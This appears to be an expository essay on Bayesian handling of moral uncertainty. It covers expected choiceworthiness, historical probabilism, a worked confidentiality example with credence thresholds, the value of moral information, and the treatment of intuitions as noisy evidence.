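# Bayesian approaches to moral uncertainty and conflicts between norms and rewards

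## Moral uncertainty and the ideas needed to reason about it

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or valuable that would remain even if a person knew all the non-moral facts. A Bayesian approach assigns a probability to each moral possibility, uses Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities as evidence comes in, and uses them to compare the available options. Philosophers have applied this approach to human choices and beliefs, and computer scientists have applied it to machines that learn how to behave. In both fields, moral requirements conflict with each other and with the agent's other goals, and there is no agreed way to determine how much each should count.

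*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. If she doubts that the nets last that long, her uncertainty is factual, and a good field study would remove it. Even if she has read the studies and trusts them, she may not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This uncertainty is moral, and more research on bed nets would not resolve it. Most real decisions involve both kinds of uncertainty, and philosophers usually hold the facts fixed to study the moral kind alone.

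People can be uncertain about different kinds of moral questions. Someone may not know whether the true general theory is utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, or a duty-based view, on which some acts are wrong even when they do more good. Someone else may have no general theory in mind and wonder only whether a particular norm applies. A norm is a specific moral or social requirement, such as keeping a confidence, and its limits are often unclear. For example, a person who has promised secrecy may not know whether the promise covers a secret that puts a stranger in danger. And a person who is sure that two considerations both apply may not know how much weight to give each. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a government that is deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know that the tax would make people now alive worse off and would,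 on balance, raise the welfare of people in the future, but they don't know how to weigh these effects against each other.

A doubt about whether a norm applies is sometimes a doubt about a fact. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* gives the example of a person who wants to eat meat but is not sure whether Friday, a day of abstinence, has begun. He could settle this by checking a clock. The theologians were still willing to treat it as a doubt about the law, because he needs to know whether he may eat.

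One formal treatment can cover all of these moral doubts. MacAskill and colleagues use "theory" to mean a complete moral theory, a partly specified one, or a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Doubt about how much weight a consideration deserves can then be treated as doubt about which of many theories is right, where the theories differ only in the number they assign to that weight.

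MacAskill and colleagues also think that most people should have more moral doubt than they do, because ethical arguments are long, a single mistake in one can overturn its conclusion, and well-read, reflective people go on disagreeing. They add that people tend to be overconfident. In psychological experiments, subjects who called themselves 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence about moral beliefs, because experimenters can check answers about spelling but have no established set of correct answers for ethics. Applying the finding to ethics is therefore an argument by analogy, as MacAskill and colleagues recognise.

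Much of the case for handling moral doubt in the same way as doubt about facts rests on two examples. In the first, which MacAskill and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor, Susan, has a patient with one of two equally likely conditions. Drug A cures the first condition but kills a patient who has the second. Drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either. Susan knows that B is not the best drug for this patient, whichever condition he has, but it would be reckless to give him anything else. In the second example, she knows all the facts. She has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. If she gives it all to the woman, the woman will live at a welfare level of 50, where 100 is full health. If she gives it all to the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee will live at 100. If she splits it, each will live at 49. Susan thinks it equally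 likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, while each of the other choices is extremely wrong on one of them.

MacAskill and colleagues infer that a rational and conscientious person would split, just as they would give drug B. They call such an option "appropriate" to distinguish it from what is in fact right. Some critics accept the conclusion about drug B but reject the one about splitting, because they think doubts about morality itself have no bearing on what one ought to do.

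### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. If exactly one of several theories is true, a person's credences in them add up to 1. Loewer (1998), in *Probability theory and epistemology*, reports a long-standing objection that people do not have precise degrees of belief. MacAskill and colleagues answer that their arguments would work equally well with imprecise credences. That seems fair for the general arguments, though in a close decision the exact credence can determine the choice. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the relevant credences are those a person actually has or those her evidence would justify, which differ when she forms beliefs carelessly.

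Choiceworthiness is the score a moral theory gives an option, and it reflects how strong the reasons for the option are on that theory. An option is permissible on a theory if no available alternative scores higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* warns against treating the score as a measure of good consequences, because it can also reflect who acts and from what motive. Someone who believes in duties can therefore use it too. Some theories only rank options, while others also give meaning to the size of the gaps between scores, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and far better than a third. Even then, the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so adding the same constant to all of a theory's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number,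 doesn't change the theory.

A reward is a number that a learning agent is trained to accumulate. The designer may intend it to represent a task, a norm or a moral theory. Unlike a reward, which is whatever signal the designer supplies, choiceworthiness is a claim about reasons and can be mistaken. Norms and rewards conflict when an agent can earn a high reward while violating a norm that the reward leaves out. For example, a program that earns one point for every person it helps still earns that point if it breaks a confidence in the process, unless the reward also accounts for confidentiality.

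### Expected value and Bayes' rule

The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV(A) = Σ P(O) × V(O), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O of option A.

Historians usually trace the idea of expected value to the mathematics of gambling, particularly the letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in 1654. Schuessler (2026), in *Probabilitas*, points to a second route, through insurance. Scholastic writers wanted to know what premium was just, and in 1646 the Jesuit Pedro de Oñate held that the premium should double if the risk doubles. If a cargo worth 1,000 ducats has a 0.05 probability of sinking, the insurer's expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0 = 50 ducats. If the probability is 0.10, the expected loss is 100 ducats. On any single voyage, the insurer loses either 1,000 ducats or nothing.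 The expected loss summarizes the gamble by combining the probability of the loss with its size.

Bayes' rule governs how the probability should move when evidence arrives. It uses three quantities. The prior is the credence in a hypothesis before the evidence, the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. In words, the posterior equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

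P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E) is itself an average: the likelihood of E on each rival hypothesis, weighted by the prior of that hypothesis.

Suppose the ship fails to arrive on the day it is due. A sunken ship is certain to miss the date, so the likelihood under "sunk" is 1. If one safe ship in five is late, the likelihood under "safe" is 0.2. Then P(E) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, and the posterior for "sunk" is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 0.21. The insurer's expected loss rises from 50 ducats to about 208, but the ship is still probably safe, because the prior for "sunk" was low and lateness is common. The arithmetic is the same for moral hypotheses, but it is much harder to identify what counts as evidence for or against them.

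### The confidentiality case

An adviser has learned a secret from a client, and disclosing it would help a third party. The adviser can disclose it, ask for the client's consent first, or stay silent. The adviser knows all the relevant facts about each option, and the options' scores already include any chance that the client will refuse. But the adviser does not know which of two moral theories is true. On the welfare theory, W, what counts is how well people fare. On the duty theory, D, breaking a confidence is a grave wrong, and even pressing the client for consent is a slight wrong.

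| Option | Score on W (credence 0.6) | Score on D (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the secret | 10 | −30 |
| Ask the client's consent first | 6 | −2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

The adviser should disclose if W is true and stay silent if D is true. Asking first is not the best option under either theory. The case therefore has the same structure as Susan's, with uneven credences.

The numbers are stipulated rather than measured, and a different adviser might reasonably start from others. Comparing them across columns also requires a large assumption, that both columns use the same scale, so that a point on D is worth as much as a point on W. Only on that assumption is the breach of confidence, which scores 30 points below silence on D, three times as serious as silence, which scores 10 points below the breach on W. Dividing every D score by ten would not change the duty theory taken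 by itself, but it would reverse that comparison. Whether anything could make one such scale the correct one is disputed, but we assume a shared scale for now.

### From probabilism to the modern debate

Catholic theologians debated how to act under moral doubt before probability was expressed as a number. For them, as Schuessler explains, an opinion was probable if wise men upheld it and good arguments supported it, so an opinion and its denial could both be probable. The older norm was to follow either the more probable opinion or the safer one, meaning the one with less risk to the soul. In the late 1570s Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, taught instead that a person may act on a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. This doctrine, probabilism, won over most Catholic theologians within a few decades. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia,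 the prevailing view among probabilists was that the independent support of five or six learned and prudent theologians was enough to make an opinion solidly probable.

Rival schools differed over how much support a permissive opinion needed. According to Catholic Answers, tutiorists required it to be most probable, if not certain, while laxists accepted slight probability. Between these extremes, probabiliorists required it to be more probable than the opposing opinion, and equiprobabilists required it to be equally probable or nearly so. In the adviser's (anachronistic) terms, the opinion that disclosure is permissible has a credence of 0.6, which would satisfy every school except the tutiorists, and none of these thresholds depends on the −30.

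The theologians did consider gravity, but mostly as grounds for exceptions. A serious risk to body or soul could override the licence to follow a merely probable opinion. So could another person's established rights, and for that reason the doctrine might well not have applied to the client's secret. If a man was certain that he had owed a debt but unsure whether he had paid it, the prevailing view was that he should pay at least a part in proportion to the doubt. Compensationism, a late school with few supporters, made gravity part of the rule itself. Under it, a person could act on the less safe opinion only with a reason proportionate to both the gravity of the law and the probability that the law existed. This rule comes closer than any of its rivals to multiplying a probability by a stake.

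Opposition to probabilism grew from the 1640s. Its most famous critic was Pascal, who had recently worked out the mathematics of expected value with Fermat. He satirized the doctrine in *The Provincial Letters*, the first dated 23 January 1656. Rome condemned the letters in 1657, laxism in 1679 and the strictest form of tutiorism in 1690. The schools between these two extremes kept arguing through the eighteenth century.

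Philosophers returned to the problem in the late twentieth century, often in connection with abortion. Lockhart (2000) wrote the first modern book on it, adapting decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, to moral doubt. Weatherson (2002), in the review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, describes the book's main principle as doing whatever you are most confident is morally permissible. A diner who is certain that eating tofu is permissible but only nearly certain about steak should therefore order the tofu. Lockhart amended the principle for cases where rightness comes in degrees, saying that one should then maximise expected rightness instead of the probability of acting rightly. His test cases included patient confidentiality.

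Twenty years later, MacAskill and colleagues still counted only that one book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length in modern times. In their own book, the second, they choose the rule based on the information available. They take an expectation when theories give meaningful quantities on a common scale, and use other methods otherwise.

There are several views on how to act under moral uncertainty. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted average score across moral theories. My Favourite Theory means doing what is best according to the single theory in which one has most credence, and a closely related approach is to pick the option most likely to be permissible. Externalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that what one ought to do depends on the true moral principles,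 not on one's beliefs about them. Other proposals give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Some rescale the theories' scores to a common spread before averaging them, while others treat the theories as voters in an election or parties to a bargain.

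## Choosing by expected choiceworthiness

MEC selects the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, EC:

EC(a) = Σ p(T) × CW_T(a)

The sum runs over the theories T, p(T) is the agent's credence in T, and CW_T(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on T. This is the expected value formula with moral theories in place of outcomes. In the confidentiality case, with credence 0.6 in the welfare theory W and 0.4 in the duty theory D, it gives these results:

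| Option | Calculation | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the secret | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) | −6 |
| Ask the client's consent first | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−2) | 2.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 | 0 |

The adviser should therefore ask. Disclosure ranks last, below even silence, although the adviser thinks disclosure is more likely than not to be the best option.

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) remark that philosophers had often treated this rule as the default but said little in its favour. They defend it only for theories that share a scale, and some philosophers think no two theories do.

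### The analogy with factual uncertainty

The main argument for MEC is that moral doubt should be treated like factual doubt. The standard way to choose under factual doubt is to maximise expected utility, whether the doubt is about biology or engineering, something people could observe or something they would have to work out, a contingent truth or a necessary one. MacAskill and Ord think it would be arbitrary to use a different method because the doubt is about morality.

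MacAskill and Ord argue that people can have credences in moral theories even if moral truths are necessary. If they are, utilitarianism doesn't have a chance of being true in the sense that a coin has a chance of landing heads. MacAskill and Ord compare this to a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been different, but someone who has not worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to $1 for the bet. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this departs from standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every necessary truth, and they leave that problem for another time. The same problem arises for anyone who reasons about unproved mathematics.

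The analogy between factual and moral doubt is harder to resist when a person cannot tell which kind she has. Suppose someone is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, a factual matter, or about which capacities make a creature a person, a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt called for different methods, she might have to find out which kind hers was before deciding whether to eat chicken, and finding out could be very valuable to her. MacAskill and Ord find this bizarre. A critic who thinks moral doubt irrelevant could accept the consequence, but would then have little guidance to offer her.

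Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the usual reasons for attending to factual doubt apply almost unchanged to moral doubt. One is that "ought" implies "can". A doctor who cannot tell the cure from the poison has no reliable way to follow the instruction "prescribe the cure", so rationality cannot require that of her. Someone who does not know which moral theory is true is in the same position with the instruction "do what the true theory requires". Tarsney also argues that a person who aims at the best result but doesn't know which option will achieve it does better to limit how far she can expect to fall short than to maximise her chance of a perfect result. That seems right whether she is unsure what her act will bring about or what is worth bringing about.

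The appeal to ability is the more vulnerable of these arguments. A critic may say that people can follow the instruction after all, because anyone can discover moral truths by thinking hard enough. But anyone can also compute the thousandth digit of π, and a person who has to bet on that digit before computing it is still right to bet according to her credences.

Even if the analogy holds, it leads to MEC only with the further premise that maximising expected utility is the right response to factual doubt, as MacAskill and Ord acknowledge. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which a rational person may give extra weight to bad results, and MacAskill and Ord hold that if her theory is correct for factual risks, then a risk-weighted version of MEC is correct for moral ones. Tarsney adds that someone might handle the factual risk of violating a duty with a threshold, acting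 only when the probability of a violation is low enough. The analogy would then support using a threshold for moral doubt too, rather than maximising an expectation.

A theorem from welfare economics gives some independent support to the practice of adding up weighted scores. John Harsanyi proved it in 1955 for groups of people, and Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, put moral theories in place of the people. They compare lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose that each theory ranks lotteries in the consistent way that an expected-utility maximiser would, and that the decision-maker does too. Suppose also that whenever every theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does she. It follows that her own scores must take the form

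U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the scores on the n theories, c₀ is a constant, and none of the weights c₁ to cₙ is negative.

The theorem does not fix the weights. MEC uses credences, but an agent who gives all the weight to her favourite theory satisfies the conditions equally well. The theorem does require her to use the same weights in every choice while her moral views stay the same. An adviser who weighted D heavily in the morning and lightly in the afternoon would violate this requirement. Some people will also reject the assumption about how theories rank lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for a believer in duties, recklessly endangering someone may be a wrong even if no harm results. On such a view, the score of the harmless outcome depends on what might have happened instead, but expected utility theory requires that outcomes can be scored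 without that information.

### Dominance, stakes and hedging

MacAskill and Ord also argue from particular cases, and some of these arguments assume much less. In one case, which resembles the choice between tofu and steak, Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally, and she gives some credence to the view that animal welfare matters. The risotto is better on that view and worse on none, so it seems a mistake for her to order the foie gras. The principle is dominance: if one option is more choiceworthy than another on some theories in which a person has credence, and equally choiceworthy on the rest, it is the more appropriate choice.

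Dominance requires only that every theory with some credence gets some weight. Applying it requires no exact credences or comparisons between theories. MEC always satisfies dominance, because a positive credence times a positive difference in choiceworthiness is positive. But many other rules also satisfy it, and it settles few hard cases. In the confidentiality case, for example, no option dominates any other.

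Weatherson nonetheless thinks the principle is false, and he offers a counterexample about self-interest. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it, and he gives a little credence to the idea that appreciating beauty is good for a person. The visit has no downside. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he goes straight home. MacAskill and Ord reply that the visit does have a downside, since Bob could spend the time on something he enjoys. They change the case so that Bob has two equally long routes home, one of which passes great works of architecture, and say he should take that one. Their verdict is plausible, but the intuition behind it is weak, and it would be hard to call someone irrational for taking the other route.

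Someone has credence 0.51 that there is no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, and credence 0.49 that there is an important one. She can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Holding back is slightly wrong if the first view is true, but going ahead is gravely wrong if the second is. MacAskill and Ord think it would be reckless of her to go ahead just because she finds the first view two percentage points more likely. Agreeing with them requires a very rough intertheoretic comparison, namely that a grave wrong on one theory is worse than a slight wrong on another.

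The argument from hedging rests on the same premise and reaches a stronger conclusion. Susan, who has one vial of medicine for a woman and a chimpanzee, can calculate her expected scores if she assumes that human welfare counts equally on both of her views. Giving everything to the woman scores 50, as does giving everything to the chimpanzee (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100). Splitting the vial scores 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, although it is not the best option on either view. If she should split it anyway, then any rule that always selects an option that is best on some theory is incorrect.

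A hedge between moral views can rest on very rough comparisons of value. Tarsney imagines a newly elected world dictator who is evenly divided between the view that pleasure is what matters in a life and the view that moral and intellectual excellence is. A Spartan regime would give each citizen 100 units of excellence and no pleasure, a regime of pleasure machines would give the reverse, and a free society with a strong safety net would give 95 units of each. Nearly everyone would choose the free society. On MEC it wins as long as a unit of excellence is worth more than one nineteenth of a unit of pleasure and less than nineteen units. Someone who doubts that precise comparisons make sense could therefore still accept the hedge.

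### How sure one has to be

It is worth knowing how far the answer depends on the adviser's credence of 0.6. Let p be the credence in W and 1 − p the credence in D. Then:

EC(disclose) = 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

EC(ask) = 6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2

EC(stay silent) = 0

Asking and staying silent have equal expected choiceworthiness when 8p − 2 = 0, so p = 0.25. Disclosing and asking have equal expected choiceworthiness when 40p − 30 = 8p − 2, so p = 0.875. The adviser should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.875, and disclose when it is above 0.875.

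These thresholds describe the trade-off between the two norms. An adviser needs to be more than 87.5 per cent sure of the welfare theory, W, before breaking the confidence outright, but only 25 per cent sure before troubling the client with a request. This is more informative than saying that confidentiality matters more, or less, than helping a third party. Two advisers who disagree about ethics, one with a credence of 0.3 in W and the other with 0.8, should both make the request, because both credences fall between the thresholds.

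Each threshold comes from a ratio of stakes. Compared with asking, disclosure gains 4 points if W is true and loses 28 if D is true, so it is worth choosing only if the odds on W are better than 28 to 4, or 7 to 1. More generally, suppose an option beats its rival by g points on one theory and falls short of it by l points on the other. It has the higher expected score when the credence in the theory that favours it exceeds

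l / (l + g)

For asking against silence, this gives 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25.

The threshold for disclosure also depends on the other available options. If the client were out of reach, the adviser could only disclose or stay silent, and the threshold would be 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. An adviser with a credence of 0.8 in W should therefore disclose if the client is unreachable, but if the client is in the next room, the adviser should ask. This seems sensible, because a breach of confidence is harder to justify when most of the benefit is available without it.

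The thresholds also depend on the attitude to risk. One way to model caution is to weight the better of an option's two possible results by the square of its probability and give the remaining weight to the worse result. The adviser would then need a credence above 0.5 to ask and above about 0.935 to disclose. At a credence of 0.6, asking is still the best option. It is also the best option at 0.6 under ordinary MEC, as long as a point on D is worth between about 0.21 and 4.5 points on W.

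MacAskill and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to answer the complaint that MEC is too demanding. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries are obliged to give a large part of their income to the very poor. Most people who hear the argument reject it, but they should give its conclusion some credence, and everybody agrees that giving is at least permissible. Giving therefore appears to dominate not giving, and even a small credence in Singer's conclusion seems enough to commit people to large sacrifices.

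MacAskill and colleagues think the mistake is in how the choice is described. Someone who rejects Singer's argument should also give some credence to the view that she has most reason to spend the money on herself, her family or her friends. On that view it is slightly wrong to give, so giving does not dominate, and the answer depends on credences and stakes. To estimate the stakes, they start from the charity evaluator GiveWell's 2016 figure of about $3,200 for saving a child's life. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown to save that much money. MacAskill and colleagues think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of rescue, which suggests that the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong. The intuition becomes shaky at one in a hundred. So a credence of 0.1 in Singer's conclusion would be enough to make giving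 the appropriate choice, and a credence below 0.01 might well not be. They call the estimate very rough, and it leaves the answer unclear for a wide range of credences. But it does show that a person can doubt her rejection of Singer's argument without being committed to giving.

They also reply that the complaint counts the same consideration twice. If a moral theory demands too much, that is a reason to have less credence in it, which reduces its influence under MEC. Also rejecting MEC because of those demands would be like rejecting it because it sometimes favours vegetarian meals, on the ground that there is nothing wrong with eating meat.

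A related worry is that a single score for each option seems to leave no room for acts that go beyond duty, such as a large gift to charity, which many people think is admirable but not required. MacAskill and Ord point out that on most accounts, such an act is special because of something other than the overall strength of the reasons for it, such as the praise it deserves, so the scores can stay as they are. The difficult case is an account on which there is more reason to make the gift but keeping the money is also permissible. Here MacAskill and Ord suggest giving the gift the higher score and developing a separate theory of what is permissible under moral uncertainty. They do not supply that theory, so the rule as it stands ranks the options but does not determine which lower-ranked ones are permissible.

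A threshold is reliable only if it accounts for the relevant theories and options. Some philosophers have argued that moral doubt by itself favours vegetarianism, because eating meat may be a serious wrong and avoiding it is a small sacrifice. MacAskill and colleagues add a third option, eating whatever is cheapest and donating the savings, and assign some credence to a duty to donate. If that duty exists, a restrictive diet that takes up time and money may also be wrong. The argument for vegetarianism may still hold, but it now depends on how plausible each view is and how much is at stake under it.

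### The value of settling the moral question

An agent who is unsure what is right can sometimes think, read or take advice before acting, and can use MEC to calculate the value of doing so. Suppose the adviser could learn for certain which theory is true. The adviser would disclose and score 10 if it were W, or stay silent and score 0 if it were D. The expected score before learning the answer is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If the adviser had to act without learning it, the best available expected score would be 2.8, from asking. The difference, 3.2, is the value of learning which theory is true before acting.

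This number measures how much better the adviser can expect to choose with the answer than without it. If W is true, the adviser will disclose instead of asking the client, a gain of 4. If D is true, the adviser will stay silent instead of asking, a gain of 2. The average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. This figure excludes any value moral knowledge may have for its own sake. Waiting for the answer is worthwhile only if it lowers expected choiceworthiness by no more than 3.2 points. The adviser should wait if doing so would lower every option by 2 points on both theories, perhaps because the third party suffers in the meantime, but should ask the client now if it would lower them by 4.

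The value rises from 2.5 at a credence of 0.25 to 3.75 at 0.875, where disclosure and asking tie, and then falls to zero as the adviser becomes certain of W. It is therefore higher at 0.875 than when the adviser is evenly divided. Just above 0.875, the adviser is about to disclose and has nearly a one-in-eight chance of doing something very wrong, so a warning would be very valuable.

Nobody can simply obtain certainty about ethics, and weaker evidence is worth less. Suppose the adviser can consult a source that identifies the true theory 90 per cent of the time, whichever theory it is. By Bayes' rule, a verdict for W would raise the credence in W from 0.6 to about 0.93, which is above the threshold for disclosure. A verdict for D would lower it to about 0.14, which is below the threshold for asking the client. The adviser would therefore follow the source either way, and the consultation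 is worth 1.4. If the source is right only 75 per cent of the time, the credence moves to about 0.82 or 0.33. Asking is best at both figures, so the adviser would ask the client whatever the verdict, and the consultation is worth nothing.

MacAskill and colleagues apply the method to a charitable foundation with $10 million, which can fund malaria nets or campaigns to move hens out of cages. Every $100 provides one year of healthy human life if spent on nets, or moves 3,800 hens out of cages if spent on campaigns. The head of the foundation has credence 0.99 that the hens' conditions have no moral value, and credence 0.01 that a cage-free year for a hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The nets therefore have the higher expected value, at 100,000 healthy years compared with 38,000 for the campaigns. But if the second view is correct, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years.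 Although there is only a 1 per cent chance of discovering this, learning for certain which view is correct would have an expected value of 37,000 healthy years, or $3.7 million at the price of the nets.

They then suppose, more realistically, that the head of the foundation can only find out what most philosophers think, and that most philosophers are right 90 per cent of the time. A verdict in favour of the hens would raise her credence only from 0.01 to 0.083. That is still above 0.026, the level at which the campaigns become a better choice than the nets, and the investigation is worth about $2.3 million. This value depends heavily on the assumed reliability, which there is no good way to measure for ethics. At 75 per cent reliability, the value falls to about $300,000.

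Another example from MacAskill and colleagues depends more on how the moral views are put on a common scale. A student can become an aid worker and save a hundred lives abroad, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 per cent each. She has credence 0.95 that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as equal benefits to strangers, and credence 0.05 that they matter equally. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics if she would then know which view is correct. They hold the importance of her family fixed across the two views, so strangers count for a hundred times as much on the impartial view as on the partial one. Her uncertainty is also compatible with holding the importance of strangers fixed instead, in which case the value of knowing the answer falls by a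 factor of a hundred and she should be willing to study for only a little over three months.

### Factual and moral doubt in one calculation

MEC can handle factual and moral doubt together. Instead of a credence in each theory, the agent needs a credence in each combination of a theory T and a state of the facts s:

EC(a) = Σ p(T, s) × CW_T(a, s)

The sum now runs over all combinations of factual possibilities and moral theories. The adviser's score of 6 for asking on W already includes the chance that the client refuses. Suppose the client agrees with probability 0.6, and asking scores 10 on W if the client agrees, because the third party gets the full benefit, and 0 otherwise. On D, asking scores −2 whatever the client says. If the facts and the moral truth are independent, the probability that W is true and the client agrees is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected score of asking is 0.36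 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 2.8, as before. Hänni and Popper describe the general shortcut, which is to average over the factual possibilities first, giving each action one score per theory, and then average over the theories.

The shortcut is safe only if the agent uses the right factual probabilities for each theory, and these can differ between theories. Suppose the adviser respects the client's moral judgement. A refusal would then be some evidence that confidences matter a great deal. The adviser might think the client 80 per cent likely to agree if W is true and 30 per cent likely if D is true. The overall chance of agreement is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, but the probability that W is true and the client agrees is now 0.48, so asking scores 4.8 − 0.8 = 4. An adviser who multiplied the separate credences would undervalue asking.

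In other cases the error changes the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Podgorski (2020) that when moral and factual beliefs are correlated, a person who ignores her moral doubts will sometimes choose an option she knows is worse than another. Suppose, to invent an example, that a minister has two experts and knows that one is right about everything relevant and the other is wrong about everything, but not which is which. One says that only people matter morally and that a proposed measure would help people and harm animals. The other says that only animals matter and that the measure would help animals and harm people. Let a benefit to those who matter score 10, a harm to them −20, and doing nothing 0.

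Whichever expert is right, the measure helps those who matter, so the minister can be certain that it is better than doing nothing. Suppose that only people matter, and that the minister ignores moral doubt and acts on this truth. The measure is as likely to harm people as to help them, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and the minister rejects it. The score is also −5 if the minister considers moral doubt but treats it as independent of the facts, because half the weight then falls on combinations that the minister knows to be impossible. With joint credences, each of the two possible combinations gets a credence of 0.5, and the measure scores 10.

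## How credences in moral claims are set and revised

We have so far assumed the adviser's credence of 0.6 in the welfare theory, W. The insurer used Bayes' rule to revise the credence that the ship had sunk, with the ship's lateness as evidence. The adviser can revise the credence in W in the same way, but only if there is moral evidence.

### Intuitions as noisy data

Moral philosophers usually test theories against intuitions. In *Moral Intuition*, Bedke describes an intuition as a state in which something seems true to a person, whether or not they believe it. He compares two doctors. One has a dose of medicine that can save either one patient who needs all of it or five patients who need a fifth each. The other can save five patients only by killing a sixth for his organs. Most people find it intuitive that the first doctor may save the five and that the second may not kill the sixth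 to do so. The theory that it is always permissible to save the greater number fits the first intuition and conflicts with the second.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, proposes that moral intuitions are literally data and that moral theories are like curves fitted to them. A scientist who draws a curve through every measurement fits the errors along with the facts, and predicts badly. If she ignores the measurements and draws the simplest line she can, she misses real patterns. A Bayesian scientist therefore considers hypotheses about the quantity she is measuring together with hypotheses about the error process, which is whatever makes her measurements depart from the truth. In ethics, moral theories are hypotheses of the first kind, and hypotheses of the second kind concern whatever distorts moral judgement. The prior reflects background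 knowledge, general standards such as a preference for simplicity, and hunches.

The more error a person expects in her moral intuitions, the less an intuition should move her from her prior. If her intuitions were infallible, she could reject any theory that conflicted with one, but she could learn nothing from intuitions that would be the same whichever theory were true.

Suppose the adviser imagines a doctor who could spare a stranger a serious illness by revealing what a patient told her, and it seems to the adviser that she should reveal it. Suppose also that the adviser would have this intuition with probability 0.8 if W is true and 0.2 if the duty theory, D, is true. Then:

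P(W | intuition) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.86

This credence is just below 0.875, the point at which disclosure becomes better than asking for consent, so the adviser should still ask. If the adviser expected more error and set the likelihoods at 0.6 and 0.4, the credence would rise only to 0.69.

Odds make it easier to follow a series of updates. The adviser's odds on W start at 3 to 2, and each intuition of this strength multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. One intuition raises them to 6 to 1, and a second, independent one raises them to 24 to 1, a credence of 0.96. Disclosure requires odds of 7 to 1, so the second intuition changes the choice.

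The second intuition has this effect only if it is independent of the first, which Beckstead illustrates with a compass. The needle swings by up to 90 degrees in either direction but points north on average, so anyone who watches it long enough can work out where north is. Suppose someone takes a single reading and resets the needle to swing around that reading instead. Watching it for longer then shows only where the needle was set, which is a rough guide to north. The adviser's second intuition may be like a reading from the reset compass. Perhaps the adviser has only replaced the doctor with a lawyer, and the same vivid picture of a suffering stranger would produce the intuition whichever theory is true. In that case, given the first intuition, the second has a probability of 1 on both theories, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the credence stays at 0.86.

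Most pairs of intuitions probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the second intuition merely copies the first with probability r and is otherwise independent. It then multiplies the odds by (0.8 + 0.2r) / (0.2 + 0.8r). If r is 0.5, the odds rise to 9 to 1 and the adviser should disclose. If r is above about 0.77, they stay below 7 to 1 and the adviser should ask. Whether to break the confidence can therefore depend on how far two intuitions share a source, and there is no obvious way to measure that.

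Beckstead uses these points to criticise how philosophers treat counterexamples. He has seen colleagues reject utilitarian accounts of value mainly because it seems to them that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. They can produce many variations on the case, but if a single bias affects their intuitions about all of them, the variations add almost no evidence. Some philosophers defend the practice on the grounds that a theory can be no more plausible than its least plausible implication. This is true, but the plausibility of an implication depends on all the evidence, including the evidence for the theory. If a theory has a credence of 0.8 on other grounds and conflicts with an intuition from a process that is right 60 per cent of the time, the conflict lowers the credence to about 0.73 at worst.

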